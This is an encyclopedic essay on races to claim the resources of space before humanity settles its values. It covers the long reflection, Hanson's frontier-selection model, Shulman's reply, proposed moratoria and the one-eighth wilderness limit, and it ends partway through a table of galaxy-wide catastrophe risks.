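# Races to claim space and Earth's unowned resources before humanity has settled its values

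## What is being raced for, and what the long reflection is

Almost all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth, and nobody owns it. Since about 2018, some philosophers have argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before using those resources on a large scale. The proposal assumes that everyone waits. If one country or company launched spacecraft that could build copies of themselves from the rock and sunlight at their destination, there might be much less left to decide by the time everyone else had worked out what space is for.

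Writers on the subject call these resources the cosmic commons, meaning that anyone able to reach them could take them. Earth also has commons, such as the high seas and the deep seabed, which no state owns. Governments have had to settle who may take what there, sometimes before anyone started taking resources and sometimes after.

### Energy, stars and galaxies

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) compares human energy use with these amounts, rounding the Sun's output up to 4 × 10^26 watts, and then extends the comparison to larger scales.

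| Source of power | Watts | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 1.2 × 10^13 | |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 | about 17,000 times |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 2 billion times |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 100 billion times |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10^46 | 1 billion times |

A civilisation that captured all of the Sun's light would have about thirty trillion times the power humanity has now, without leaving the solar system.

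The last row covers only part of the universe, and a smaller part than astronomers can see. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can cover between now and the end of the universe. Ord calculates this distance by subtraction, using the distances to galaxies as they are today. Given unlimited time, light released at the Big Bang could reach a galaxy 62.9 billion light years away. In the 13.8 billion years since then, it has covered 46.4 billion of those light years. The remaining 16.5 billion light years are the radius of the reachable universe, a sphere centered on Earth that Ord calls the affectable universe.

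Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The calculation gives 17.5 billion galaxies, which Ord rounds up because counts of faint galaxies are so uncertain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use 10 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, but a twofold difference doesn't affect the dispute.

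Speed matters much more. Because the universe is expanding, a craft that averages a tenth of the speed of light can only ever get a tenth as far as light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the craft can reach only a thousandth of the matter, which is still around 20 million galaxies. These limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord points out that they may not apply if it doesn't.

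Distance also affects whether settlement can be undone. A traveller who goes more than halfway to the edge, a little over 8 billion light years, can never come back, and no signal sent from beyond that point will ever reach home.

### Self-replicating probes

Nobody could settle even the nearest thousand stars by shipping factories from Earth, so the proposals depend on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that use materials at their destination to build industry and copies of themselves. *Space governance*, a profile of the field by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that produces many more acorns. The probes might carry plans for a settlement, and perhaps human minds in digital form, instead of living people.

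No self-replicating probe exists. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord breaks the trip to another star into four hard phases: getting up to speed, surviving the voyage, slowing down, and building a base at the far end. Only the last involves copying, which lets a small start grow large. If every probe built one duplicate per round, a single probe would become 4,096 after 12 rounds. At five years per round, that would take 60 years. After 37 rounds there would be more than 130 billion probes, more than one for every star in the Milky Way on the estimate of 100 billion.

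The probes could not all reach those stars so quickly, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Once they had used up the nearby material, travel time rather than manufacturing would limit their growth. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that the entire galaxy could be settled in hops of about seven light years, with each new settlement sending craft on to the next stars.

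MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy on their count, to 99% of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in some fraction of a minute. A single probe would need as much energy as humanity now consumes in about thirteen hours. Both figures are minimums that leave out waste and the energy needed to stop. This may be why so much of the argument concerns the solar system first. Whoever captured a sizeable share of the Sun's output, for instance with a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around it), could launch probes on a scale that nobody on Earth could match.

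### The long reflection

The phrase "the long reflection" comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who set out the idea in interviews in 2018. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its prospects is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only after that does it try to achieve what it has concluded is worthwhile.

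Ord's aim for the middle phase is to reach "a final answer" to the question of which kind of future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, this would be the true one. If they do not, it would be the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allows that they may never converge, in which case the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views. A note to the passage considers a deal in which different worldviews divide the galaxies between them.

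MacAskill bases his argument on past moral errors. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People in most periods have confidently held views that later generations found abominable, and it would be surprising if our own were an exception. This gives us reason to keep our options open and work hard to find our mistakes. MacAskill compares this to choosing a career, a decision to which people should devote at least a small part of their working lives.

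Ord guesses that the long reflection would take centuries or more. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online encyclopedia, collects other suggestions ranging from thousands to millions of years. A range that wide shows that nobody has derived the figure from anything. The estimates reflect how short any of these periods looks beside the billions of years that stars will keep burning.

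Both philosophers think humanity should settle space only after the reflection, for much the same reasons. Settlement would be hard or impossible to reverse, and it would spread the settlers' values, including any mistaken ones, across an enormous number of worlds. They also think waiting would lose little, since Ord estimates that each year of delay puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of range.

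One weakness of Ord's account is its constant use of "we". In *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger discussing Ord's passages points out that the people who take part in a long reflection would be reflective people, who might come to think that everyone who disagreed with them simply hadn't thought enough. On that reading, the long reflection is partly a political process and has the usual problem of making decisions for people who never agreed to it.

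The other weakness is practical. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he does not recommend trying to slow technical progress in general, because if one country holds off from developing technologies, others may run ahead. That is in some tension with a pause in settlement lasting centuries. Ord's plan eases the tension by putting the pause after existential security, when institutions would presumably be much better at holding countries to a common decision. But if the ability to launch self-replicating probes arrives before existential security, there will be no such institutions to hold anyone back.

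MacAskill and Moorhouse think humanity might well become able to claim space before it has settled its values. They expect artificial intelligence to take over much of scientific research and produce a century's worth of technical progress in under ten years. They expect robots that build factories and more robots to follow, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. Their dates could be wrong, but the concern would still apply on a slower timetable, because there is no obvious reason to expect people to resolve the moral questions before they develop the technology.

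### Lock-in and foreclosure

Lock-in is a state in which a value, institution or distribution of power can no longer be changed. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, where MacAskill now works, uses the term for events that make them "effectively permanent". Space is one of several routes to lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill also considers institutions enforced by AI systems, a worldwide concentration of power, and the first immortal beings. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, and he attributes most of that third to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he doesn't claim to be very confident that the events will happen at all.

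Foreclosure is narrower than lock-in. It occurs when one actor's early move removes options that others would have had after reflection. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a company used up the most accessible ice on the Moon, it would foreclose every other use of that ice without making the law and politics of space any harder to change. If all the world's governments jointly adopted a constitution for space that nobody could ever amend, that would be lock-in without any single actor having moved before the others. The long reflection is meant to guard against both, but a race causes foreclosure first, probably before anyone expects to need rules against it.

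### What a first mover might do

It is easy to run together three things that an early expander could do: take resources, gain power over others, and set a precedent.

Resources are the most obvious thing to race for, because material that one party uses is no longer available to anyone else. By far the most resources lie outside the solar system, as MacAskill notes in *How to make the future better* (2025), so how countries, companies or individuals divide up other stars could shape the future for a very long time.

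Resources in space would give a country power over others mainly if they were in the solar system, where rivals are close enough to be affected. A country that gained a billion times the energy Earth receives from the Sun could outgrow the rest without using force, and perhaps without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which enlarged its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and remains powerful today largely because of that land. Russia's history shows that an early gain can outlast several changes of regime. It doesn't show that a country can outgrow others peacefully, because Russia took inhabited land by force, while asteroids are uninhabited.

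A very small act can set a precedent. 80,000 Hours worries that a race to land the first people on Mars, or to put up the first permanent buildings on the Moon, could establish uncooperative habits that persist long afterwards. MacAskill raised a similar concern in his book *What We Owe the Future*. According to Reason's review of the book, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, the norms and laws of the first settlers could determine who may use other celestial bodies at all. Precedents can also be good. 80,000 Hours points to the United States Constitution, which has lasted while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold, as a sign of what a sound founding document might do for space.

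These effects don't always occur together. A firm that sells a few tonnes of lunar ice takes almost nothing and doesn't dominate anyone, but it may settle whether taking is allowed. A probe bound for a distant galaxy might claim billions of stars for its owner without giving that owner power over anyone on Earth, because nothing could come back for millions of years. A treaty that shared out sunlight fairly within the solar system would do a lot to limit anyone's power over others, but it wouldn't affect the probe's claim.

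### Four views and where they part

Some writers expect that if space is left open to all, whoever expands fastest will end up holding the leading edge of settlement, whatever most people wanted. Others would postpone large-scale mining and settlement until humanity has finished reflecting on its values, or in some versions rule them out for good. A third group would have everyone agree on shares before anybody leaves, so that no one gains by rushing. Still others argue against waiting, including the economist Robin Hanson, who criticized the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021).

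They disagree about values, but also, to a surprising extent, about facts. One question is whether a head start lasts or whether later, faster craft overtake earlier ones. If an early lead soon fades, there is much less to fear from a country that launches while others are still talking. Another is whether anyone can enforce an agreement on a settlement so far away that a complaint takes decades to arrive. Dividing space in advance requires either such enforcement or shares that owners can defend by themselves. A third is how much would be lost by delay, counting both the galaxies that move out of reach and the dangers of a body strong enough to impose the delay. The last is whether past agreements to freeze or divide claims to land, seabed or orbits held once someone had both the means and a reason to break them.

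## The view that an open frontier goes to whoever expands fastest

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) considers what might happen if nobody coordinated the settlement of space. Robin Hanson, who criticized the long reflection more than twenty years later, was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Most earlier writers on the question were astronomers who relied on their own ideas of advanced societies. Some expected such societies to fill every available niche, while others expected them to have outgrown expansion. Hanson thought a society's character might hardly matter after a while because of frontier selection. The settlers at the outer edge of an expanding wave are the ones whose ancestors moved fastest, so the edge fills with settlers who do whatever keeps them there, even if most of the people who set out wanted something quite different.

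### Seeds and oases

In Hanson's model, space is mostly desert, with scattered oases such as stars. A seed, or self-replicating probe, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that whoever lands first at an oasis keeps it. Hanson also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, since no enforcer can travel faster than light and the seeds at the front may be moving at a substantial fraction of that speed.

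The central formula gives a colony's growth from one generation to the next:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

- G is the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver intact to the next region.
- x is the distance each seed flies, and v is its speed.
- T is the time between one generation's landing and the next. The flight takes x/v of it, so T − x/v is how long the colony grows before launching.
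- R is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds after growing that long, once it has paid for a launch site.
- C is the cost of launching one more seed. It depends on the seed's speed and on its hardness, meaning how well it survives hazards such as dust and cosmic rays.
- A is the number of seeds that must leave for one, on average, to arrive. It rises with distance and also depends on speed and hardness.

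A line of colonies advances x light-years every T years, so its overall speed is x/T. To find the leading edge, Hanson looks for the distance, timing, speed and hardness that maximize x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, since the line would die out if G were lower.

It follows that on average exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another. Suppose colonies at the edge delivered two seeds each. Some could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, deliver 1.9 seeds, and still multiply while pulling ahead of the rest. Their descendants would then form the leading edge. Settlers can keep trading surplus seeds for speed until no surplus is left, at G = 1. Many plants likewise scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up.

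With losses that high, making seeds harder is very valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, losses compound over the flight, so halving the risk reduces A, the number of seeds needed to get one through, to its square root. If A is a trillion for ordinary seeds, it would be a million for seeds twice as hard and a thousand for seeds four times as hard. A colony in that position should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources per seed for the first doubling of hardness.

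Hanson also finds from the formula that colonies at the leading edge should wait to launch until their growth has begun to slow, at least when the risk per light-year is constant. In that case, a line of colonies expands fastest if each colony launches when its average growth rate since landing, including the time spent getting established, is at its peak. Waiting raises that average as long as current growth is above it, so the average can peak only after growth has slowed.

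For the solar system, Hanson's model suggests that settlers who want their descendants at the front should stay home while economic growth is still speeding up, as it has over most of history. Hanson cautions that this holds only if the earliest settlers already behave like those selection will later favour, and that the model leaves out technical change, which matters most at the start. Even so, it is a misreading to cite the model as a reason to launch as soon as possible.

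### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Hanson. Suppose a colony starts with enough resources for one seed and grows by 5% a year, compounded continuously. Seeds fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light, and the loss rate is 0.1 per light-year. For one seed to arrive, the colony must launch e^(0.1 × 100) = e^10 of them, or about 22,000. It needs 200 years to grow that much, because e^(0.05 × 200) is also e^10. The flight takes another 200 years, so the frontier advances 100 light-years every 400 years. That is a quarter of the speed of light, or half the speed of the seeds.

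If each colony keeps half of its resources for its own ends, such as comfort, art or a larger population, it needs one more doubling, which takes about 14 years, before it can launch the same 22,000 seeds. Over a journey of a million light-years, which has 10,000 hops, these delays put the colonists about 139,000 years behind a rival that kept nothing. Keeping a smaller share causes a much shorter delay.

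| Share kept back at each colony | Delay per hop | Delay over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 14 years | 139,000 years |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 21,000 years |
| A hundredth | 10 weeks | 2,000 years |
| A billionth | 0.6 seconds | under 2 hours |

The rival's journey takes four million years, so a line that kept half its resources would take only about 3.5% longer. It would eventually lose a long enough race, but the Milky Way is only about a thousand of these hops across. With a head start of 14,000 years, the line would cross the whole galaxy before its rival caught up.

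Doubling the hop length to 200 light-years would halve the number of stops and so halve every delay over a million light-years, but each colony would have to launch about 485 million seeds. With steady growth and steady losses, the fastest line moves at the same speed whatever its hop length, so the example has to assume one. In Hanson's model, some hop lengths are better than others because growth slows.

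### Behind the leading edge

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the front, so what happens there matters more than life at the edge. In the 1998 paper, Hanson compares the passing wave of settlers to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the front instead of building anything that lasts.

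A wave of this kind could already have passed Earth. That would explain why a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found none with more than 1% of its light blocked by surrounding matter, such as large solar collectors. But Hanson concedes that the lack of visible signs of civilisation isn't puzzling if expanding civilisations are extremely rare. Because both explanations fit, the lack of signs is poor evidence for the model.

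About ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* again described a race at the frontier but changed the account of what the race leaves behind. Life at the front is still "rapacious and hardscrapple", with almost nothing spent on luxuries. But a colony that launches its seeds may use up almost everything rather than all of it, and a few settlers may give up the race and stay. Competition selects against this only weakly, as the row for a hundredth in the table suggests. The settlers who stay could develop their own oasis and then repopulate the abandoned ones nearby. The region would fill up, and its first holders could keep it indefinitely, because invading even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the invader could gain.

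This concedes a lot, because the values that govern most of settled space would then depend on which settlers happened to stay behind, which Hanson calls somewhat arbitrary. Speed would determine who could leave settlers behind, but not what those settlers valued. Hanson also gave the whole set of assumptions modest odds, at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

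### Racing first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that settlers with good aims need not lose the race. He imagined two civilisations that begin expanding from neighbouring places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, while the Locusts care only about spreading. But the Eudaimonians can also travel at nearly top speed to the farthest galaxies within reach, and only then start using what they have claimed.

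The Eudaimonians need to carry only an extra instruction on the way. A probe already needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical data, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to it and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had gone ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Luck, such as a meteorite impact or an awkward gap between stars, would make far more difference. Shulman argues that the Locusts would therefore take about half of everything, not all of it.

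Shulman suggested instructing the probes to obey orders sent later, rather than giving them a final goal at launch. People could then launch before they had settled their values and keep reflecting while the probes travelled. On Ord's estimate of how much of the reachable universe is lost to delay, a signal sent after a thousand years of reflection could still reach all but about one part in five million of it. This could allow both the race and the long reflection, but only if the probes still obey when the orders arrive and people at home agree on who may send them.

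Whether Hanson or Shulman is closer to the truth depends a lot on the number of generations. In an endless universe, even a difference of one part in a trillion would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. But the reachable universe is finite, which limits the number of rounds of selection. Probes might reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, leaving almost no room for selection within the galaxy, though it might still operate between galaxies. Hanson rules out anything like this by assuming that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage.

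Shulman also expected values to remain stable. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so a probe's goals should mutate far less often than genes do. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes a similar point about advanced AI systems, which need not age or die and which people might be able to reset if their goals drifted. Error correction would stop Eudaimonians from turning into Locusts, but someone could still build Locusts from the start. Hanson's model requires settlers who differ from one another, and they could differ from the day they set out. After that, accurate copying helps selection, because a fast-expanding lineage has to pass on whatever made it fast.

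Shulman doubted that many people would build Locusts, because the first launches would take a huge mobilisation and it is hard to rally people around replication for its own sake. His argument seems right for popular movements, but less obviously so for a small group with its own factories.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later gave this kind of argument a name. His *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers whether people with good values can keep up with their rivals by copying whatever those rivals do to gain influence. This doesn't always work. If groups gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values, a majority can copy a minority but not the other way around.

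In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail for Locusts. He imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for making paperclips, would do that. Shulman had responded to this worry in advance, arguing that Eudaimonians would also burn resources whenever the extra speed gained them more than they burned, and would stop as unclaimed places ran out. The disagreement is partly about how much speed burning a galaxy would add. Less reflective settlers may also have an edge, Carlsmith adds, because they don't stop to ask whether their methods are wrong, and the long reflection would require everyone to give up that edge.

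### How much a race would burn

The formula in Hanson's paper describes how the fastest settlers would behave, but it doesn't estimate what share of all matter and energy they would use up. It therefore doesn't show that a race would destroy most of the resources being raced for, as the word "burning" in the paper's title suggests. Anders Sandberg later tried to estimate that share.

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI, suggested during the discussion of Hanson's draft in March 1998 that only settlers near a border would feel pressure to move fast, so the interior of each region might stay relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list reply, Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

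More recently, in an online exchange about strategy-stealing, Wei Dai defended the worry about waste with a model of his own. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by using up what they have. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends. If A spends c_A and B spends c_B, A ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

At the equilibrium, each player spends 0.25, half of its holdings. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without spending anything, each would have had 1, so each loses a quarter of what it could have had.

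That result depends on extra resources always securing a larger share, which others in the exchange doubted. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy and gains less than 1% in speed. If a tiny fraction of a star's output can launch a vast number of probes at close to light speed, there is little reason to burn the rest. Wei Dai answered that settlers could use the surplus to launch more ships instead of faster ones. He also thought that direct flights might be impractical beyond some distance, and that settlers might extract a star's energy quickly, for example with small black holes. Colonies well behind the first launches would then keep finding new targets worth burning resources to reach.

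One participant had thought Hanson was probably right about the waste, but lowered the chance to about 30% after looking into it. Racing settlers might use most of the starlight given off during the race and still use less than a millionth of what the galaxy contains. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (Forethought, 2026) also regards the size of the waste as unclear. Frontier selection doesn't depend on the waste being large, because the fastest settlers could take over the leading edge while burning very little, and what they wanted would still matter.

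### Who could stop the race

If every settler wants resources for some further purpose, a wasteful race leaves them all worse off, so they all have a reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements. Locusts have no such reason, because they would gain nothing they value from a slower race. The only remedy is to prevent anyone from creating them or to stop them from growing powerful. Carlsmith finds the control this would take frightening, since it could lead to totalitarian rule or permanent stagnation, but he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of that control. He is also less sure than some that a Locust world would be worthless, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and such intelligence may come with consciousness.

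Even an agreement that everyone accepts may favour the reckless. Wei Dai illustrated this with a game in which player A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0, and both value mutual ruin at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or gamble, which gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B has the same choice, and if both pass, each wins half the time. B would gamble, because gambling is worth 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from gambling, 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders because it cares what happens to the world if B wins.

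In October 2000, Hal Finney suggested on a mailing list that a colonising agency could prevent a race to expand by locking certain principles into its daughter colonies. Hanson's reply, *Re: predictions if wave passed here* (2000), compared the settlers to firms trying to keep prices high. All of them gain if the agreement holds, but each gains more by secretly breaking it. A single agency could assign places and take its time, but any "sooners" who got out ahead would have moved on by the time the colonial police arrived. Stopping them would take a technology for projecting force farther and faster than colonists can reproduce, which Hanson found hard to imagine. Forethought's recent proposal would avoid the need to catch them by putting enforcement on board every probe.

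According to Hanson, as long as the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating rapidly, later and richer expeditions could overrun anyone who had left against the rules. That becomes harder as growth slows. But in the 1998 model, this slowdown is also when settlers who prioritize speed should leave. If both arguments are right, punishing early leavers becomes harder just as leaving becomes most attractive, so any agreement would have to be in force before then.

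Assadi lists three conditions, any of which could in principle keep competition from determining humanity's future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders. He uses the spread of farming as an example of competition determining an outcome. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread over most of the world, although probably few people would have chosen it.

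Of these conditions, a defensive advantage seems to help least with unclaimed space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders will have the advantage at about 80%, and inferred that leaving Locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. But in Hanson's model, the first settler at an oasis already keeps it, and settlers still race. Strong defences protect territory that people already hold, so they don't help people who are still deciding whether to claim any.

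## The view that space should be held back, for a time or for good

Hanson thought that nobody could catch settlers once they had left. Stopping them from leaving would be easier, and several writers want governments to agree to do so before anyone is able to go. Some propose a delay until people have worked out what to do with the resources. Others think that settling other planets and stars would make humanity less safe whenever it happened, and that it might be better never to start.

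### Ways to buy time

Without an agreement between governments, MacAskill expects the rule in space to be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to grab a resource holds on to it indefinitely. He expects this because, as he argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, star systems may be defence-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. In that case, later wars would not redistribute them. Owners might sell some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. An auction would favour whoever happened to be richest at the time, and a more principled procedure could rest on a mistaken principle. MacAskill therefore wants people to have more time to think about the first allocation.

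They might also have better advice by then. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement against sending settlement probes beyond the solar system, either for now or without widespread approval. Society could then use superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) to help work out how to govern settlement. If such AI speeds up moral and political thinking as much as they expect it to speed up science, the wait could be much shorter than the centuries Ord had in mind.

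*How to make the future better* lists restrictions of varying strictness. Governments could ban anyone from owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources. They could allow use only with multilateral approval, for instance from the United Nations. They could sign non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, the principles for lunar exploration that the United States has agreed with other countries. Or they could simply encourage a norm. Any of these could cover launches into orbit, mining within the solar system, or only what lies beyond it.

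A restriction could also start only when a set condition is met. MacAskill suggests "if-then" agreements that would take effect only once AI had begun to accelerate its own development very rapidly, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. A mining company would lose little by accepting the second rule today, since 1% of the world economy is more than a trillion dollars a year. But the trigger might leave governments very little time to act. If the space economy doubled every year from that point and Earth's did not grow, the two would be the same size in less than seven years, so governments would need to write the rules beforehand. They would also have to decide what counts as part of the space economy, because most of today's space revenue comes from satellites that serve people on Earth.

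MacAskill's most modest proposal is to add a clause to any new space law or treaty making travel beyond the solar system, or claims to own anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such trips only if inspectors had verified that they were for science. He thinks a negotiator could get this clause accepted without much resistance, because governments and companies regard very rapid expansion as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. But a government that signs because the subject seems irrelevant has given no sign that it would keep its word once the subject became important.

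The last of these devices is an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill proposes that new laws and institutions for space should likewise end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless governments renew them. The limit could instead be a set amount of computation, which would make sense if AI systems were doing most of the thinking.

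MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and started negotiating definitive ones in 1969, which came into force in 1973. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States, presumably because those countries would soon have a chance to change them. The case shows that an expiry date can help an agreement get started. But Intelsat's members all wanted the satellites to keep working, so it doesn't show that countries would keep renewing a ban that some of them wanted to end.

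### One-eighth of the solar system

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that people develop no more than one-eighth of the solar system for as long as economic growth remains exponential. An eighth of the asteroid belt would still provide more than a million times as much iron as all the ore reserves now known on Earth.

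The one-eighth limit comes from the arithmetic of doubling. When use of a resource grows at a steady rate, its last three doublings take it from an eighth to a quarter, then to a half, then to everything. Elvis and Milligan argue that people are bad at judging this kind of growth and rarely notice a limit before those last doublings. At 3.5% a year, use doubles about every 20 years. They calculate that a space economy growing at that rate would take about 400 years to reach one-eighth and another 60 to use up the rest. Stopping at an eighth would give people those 60 years to change an economy that had depended on growth for centuries.

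A limit of one-eighth gives 60 years' warning only if growth is slow. If use doubled every year, as it might in the robot-built economy that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the last three doublings would take three years. To get 60 years' warning, people would have to stop at about one part in a billion billion. Faster growth strengthens the argument for a limit, but the limit would have to be far lower than one-eighth.

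The limit also doesn't specify which eighth people may use. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* suggests that Valles Marineris, the enormous canyon on Mars, might always remain off-limits, and that it might be a shame to mine the ice in Saturn's rings. Elvis and Milligan would allow trades between places. If a large population on Mars needed more than an eighth of the planet, people could protect more of the asteroid belt in return. Milligan calls the principle "a conversation shaper". Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, distinguishes conservationist and constructivist approaches. The principle falls between them, since it would treat a small part of the solar system as a construction site and the rest as wilderness.

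The one-eighth limit does rather little to guard against a race, because it restricts what humanity takes as a whole but not how much of that goes to one country. An eighth of the Sun's output is about 250 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a country that captured all of it would dominate everyone else without breaking the rule.

### Colonies that grow apart

People who want to hold space back for good worry more about what settlers would do to one another than about using space up. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space increases the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects. In an online discussion of interstellar travel, one commenter recalled Deudney's view that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be the point of no return, because its culture would drift from Earth's and nobody on Earth could control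 what it did. If so, a ban on leaving the solar system would come too late to prevent the danger.

Before Deudney's book came out, it inspired a paper by the philosopher Phil Torres, who summarized the argument for Nautilus in 2018. Torres expects people on different worlds to become different species, partly through natural selection but mostly through technology that alters bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and politics would also diverge, until some groups doubted whether others were conscious. Groups that can't read each other's intentions face what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. One side arms itself for protection, the other mistakes this for preparation to attack and arms in response, and war becomes more likely even if both want peace.

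People on Earth have two main ways out of this trap, and Torres doubts that either would work between stars. One is a government with a monopoly on force. But a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach Gliese 581, a star 20.4 light-years away, so it would arrive too late to stop an attack there. The other is deterrence, the threat of retaliation. But with billions of species in the galaxy, a victim might not know who had attacked it. Defences have also often lagged behind weapons, and a civilisation could be wiped out during a short period of weakness. Even a peaceful civilisation might therefore attack a neighbour first.

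The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in any war between stars. They would know the territory and could concentrate their forces, while the invaders would be years from their supplies. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Anyone who only wanted resources could go to an empty star instead. Even if settlers held 99% of the Milky Way, about a billion stars would still be free.

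This is a good answer to the threat of conquest, because the distances that Torres says rule out policing would also make invasion very difficult. It is a weaker answer to an attacker who only wants to destroy. Such an attacker could kill everyone in the galaxy with a weapon that copied itself from local materials. They would not need to scatter the Milky Way's stars, which Ćirković calculates would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns.

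Ćirković also doubts that future beings would be aggressive. He argues that natural selection produced aggression and territorial feeling, and that beings who design their own descendants would not pass these traits on. Yet he later argues that a civilisation devoted to making spaceships would outcompete one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. This is also a form of selection, very close to what Hanson expected at the frontier. Beings without inherited aggression could still come into conflict if those that spread fastest were those that took the most.

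Ćirković's objection about scale is more convincing. Signals within the solar system take minutes or hours. Delays between nearby stars would be years or decades, comparable to those in ancient empires, and only much longer delays would isolate people as thoroughly as Torres imagines. He therefore finds it naive to expect a Mars colony to lead to new species and deadly wars. Deudney's worry about Mars, at least as the commenter remembered it, is harder to dismiss because it concerns control, and Britain lost its American colonies even though it could exchange letters with them within a few months.

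Ćirković's most serious charge is that Torres's argument would justify repression on Earth. New technology will produce very different kinds of people here too, and they will live much closer together. If diversity leads to war, a government would have reason to suppress it everywhere. Ćirković finds this repugnant and says history's worst crimes came from attempts to make people alike. Torres could reply that people on one planet can share a government, which Torres thinks is impossible for people spread over a galaxy. But keeping everyone on one planet would itself take a lot of force once many people could leave.

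### Risks that grow with the number of settlers

Jordan Stone reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that settlers will want to fight. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers catastrophes that could spread through an entire galaxy and that any one of its settled star systems might start. Stone gives rough guesses for each, of which these are four:

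| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Hostile superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay, a change in empty space that destroys everything it reaches and spreads at the speed of light | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |

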